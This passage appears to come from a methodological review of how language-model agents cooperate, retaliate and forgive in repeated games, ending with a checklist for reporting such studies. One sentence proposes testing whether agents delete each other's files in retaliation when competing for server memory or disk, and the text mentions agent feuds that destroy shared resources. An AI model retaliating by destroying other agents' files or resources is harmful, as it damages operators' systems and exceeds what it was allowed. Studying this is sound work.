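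Models often behave consistently when the wording stays the same. Many of the counts that Pal and colleagues report are 0 or 50 out of 50. *Can LLMs effectively provide game-theoretic-based scenarios for cybersecurity?* (2025) measures consistency in the repeated prisoner's dilemma both over ten repetitions of the same game and between languages. Both are worth reporting because a model can be highly consistent across repetitions but inconsistent between languages. Wording can also change questionnaire results. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which paraphrasing the prompts gave the same model nearly opposite personality profiles.

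A score is *valid* if it measures what its name suggests. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) lists three kinds of evidence from other variables: correlations with related traits, weak or no correlations with unrelated traits, and correlations with later outcomes. If the responsiveness slope in a punishment game measures a disposition, a model with a steep slope should also cooperate much less after being exploited in the prisoner's dilemma. The slope should have little or no correlation with mathematics scores, and it should predict whether a model gets into feuds when it does real work.

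Nobody appears to have tested whether those two measures of retaliation are correlated in language models. The evidence on cooperation in general is mixed. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) compared twelve models with people, whose cooperation usually declines over repeated rounds. Three models reproduced the decline in a repeated dilemma, but only one did so in a public goods game, so at least two followed the human pattern in only one of the games. *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models* (2026) offers a way to test something narrower, whether an agent behaves consistently across different descriptions of the same one-shot game. The method trains a statistical model on the agent's choices under some descriptions and checks how well that model predicts the agent's choices under a new one.

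#### Predicting conduct in richer settings

The best evidence that games can predict conduct elsewhere comes from Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026), in *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*. They scored 41 open-weight models on six group games, then had teams of agents analyse data and write scientific reports under a shared budget. In one of the games, everyone's payoff depends on the lowest effort in the group. Models that put more effort into such coordination games produced more accurate reports, even after the researchers controlled for general ability. Kumar and colleagues conclude that cooperative disposition is a distinct and measurable property of language models.

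Han and colleagues conclude almost the opposite, that cooperation scores are not fixed traits of a model. The two findings are compatible. Kumar and colleagues compared models with between 0.6 and 70 billion parameters, whose behaviour probably differs a great deal, and averaged each model's choices over 50 simulations per game. Large differences between agents and many observations both raise reliability. An alternative prompt also made no difference to their analysis of the games. Han and colleagues examined how much a single model's score can change, and their results are a reason not to judge a model by one set of payoffs.

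Neither study shows that forgiveness or retaliation predicts anything. One of Kumar and colleagues' games let agents pay 1 token to take 2 from a member of their group, but they scored the game by how much agents took from a shared pool. A direct test would measure responsiveness and forgiveness in games, then give the same models tasks that compete for a server's memory or disk space. If the models with steep responsiveness slopes also deleted each other's files in retaliation, the slope would be useful for predicting behavior outside the games.

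### Deserved and undeserved punishment

Retaliation can deter attacks or protect free riding. A single retaliation score combines the two, and it depends on the share of punishment in the test that is deserved. Suppose agent X returns 0.2 points per point of deserved punishment and 0.8 per point of undeserved punishment, while agent Y does the reverse. If half the punishment in the test is deserved, both average 0.5. If three quarters of it is deserved, X averages 0.35 and Y 0.65.

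It is hard to decide who deserved punishment. Kamei and Tabero's rule compares the target's contribution with the group average, so someone who contributes 18 tokens when the others each contribute 20 deserves punishment, while someone who contributes 2 when the others contribute nothing doesn't. A punishment can also be deserved but excessive, such as ten points for a shortfall of two tokens.

Researchers can avoid most of these disputes by punishing only full contributors and complete free riders, as suggested earlier for feuds, and by punishing both equally hard. The combined figure still matters to an operator because a feud destroys the same resources no matter who was right.

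A version of this test can be run in the prisoner's dilemma with two past rounds. If an agent exploited its partner and the partner then exploited it, the partner's defection was arguably deserved. When Pal and colleagues described such a history, GPT-5 was willing to cooperate, although it had never forgiven an exploitation when it saw only the last round. GPT-4o defected whether it saw one round or two. Both models have a forgiveness rate of 0 based on one round, so they differ only when given the longer history.

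### What a study should report

No study can test every wording or every game, as the May audit acknowledges, but readers need to know what the researchers tried and what they left untested. A study of conflict between AI agents should report at least:

- the exact prompts, model versions and settings, including how much of the past each agent could see and whether it could tell who had harmed it;
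- the payoffs, the price and limits of punishment, and what the agents knew about when the game would end;
- how the provocations came about, and what the agents did in matched games without one;
- each measure separately, with its definition, the number of opportunities behind it and a margin of error;
- the minimum length of a feud and of a peace, and how many feuds the end of the game or an empty budget cut short;
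- the share of pairs that never reconciled, with results for each pairing as well as for copies of the same model;
- how much the agent lost to a constant defector, alongside any measure of forgiveness;
- responses to deserved and undeserved punishment, with the rule that separates them;
- the results under several wordings and at least two payoff scales, including those that changed the conclusion;
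- how well the agents understood the payoffs, how many answers the software couldn't interpret and what it recorded instead;
- for any combined index, the formula and the rankings that other reasonable weights would give.
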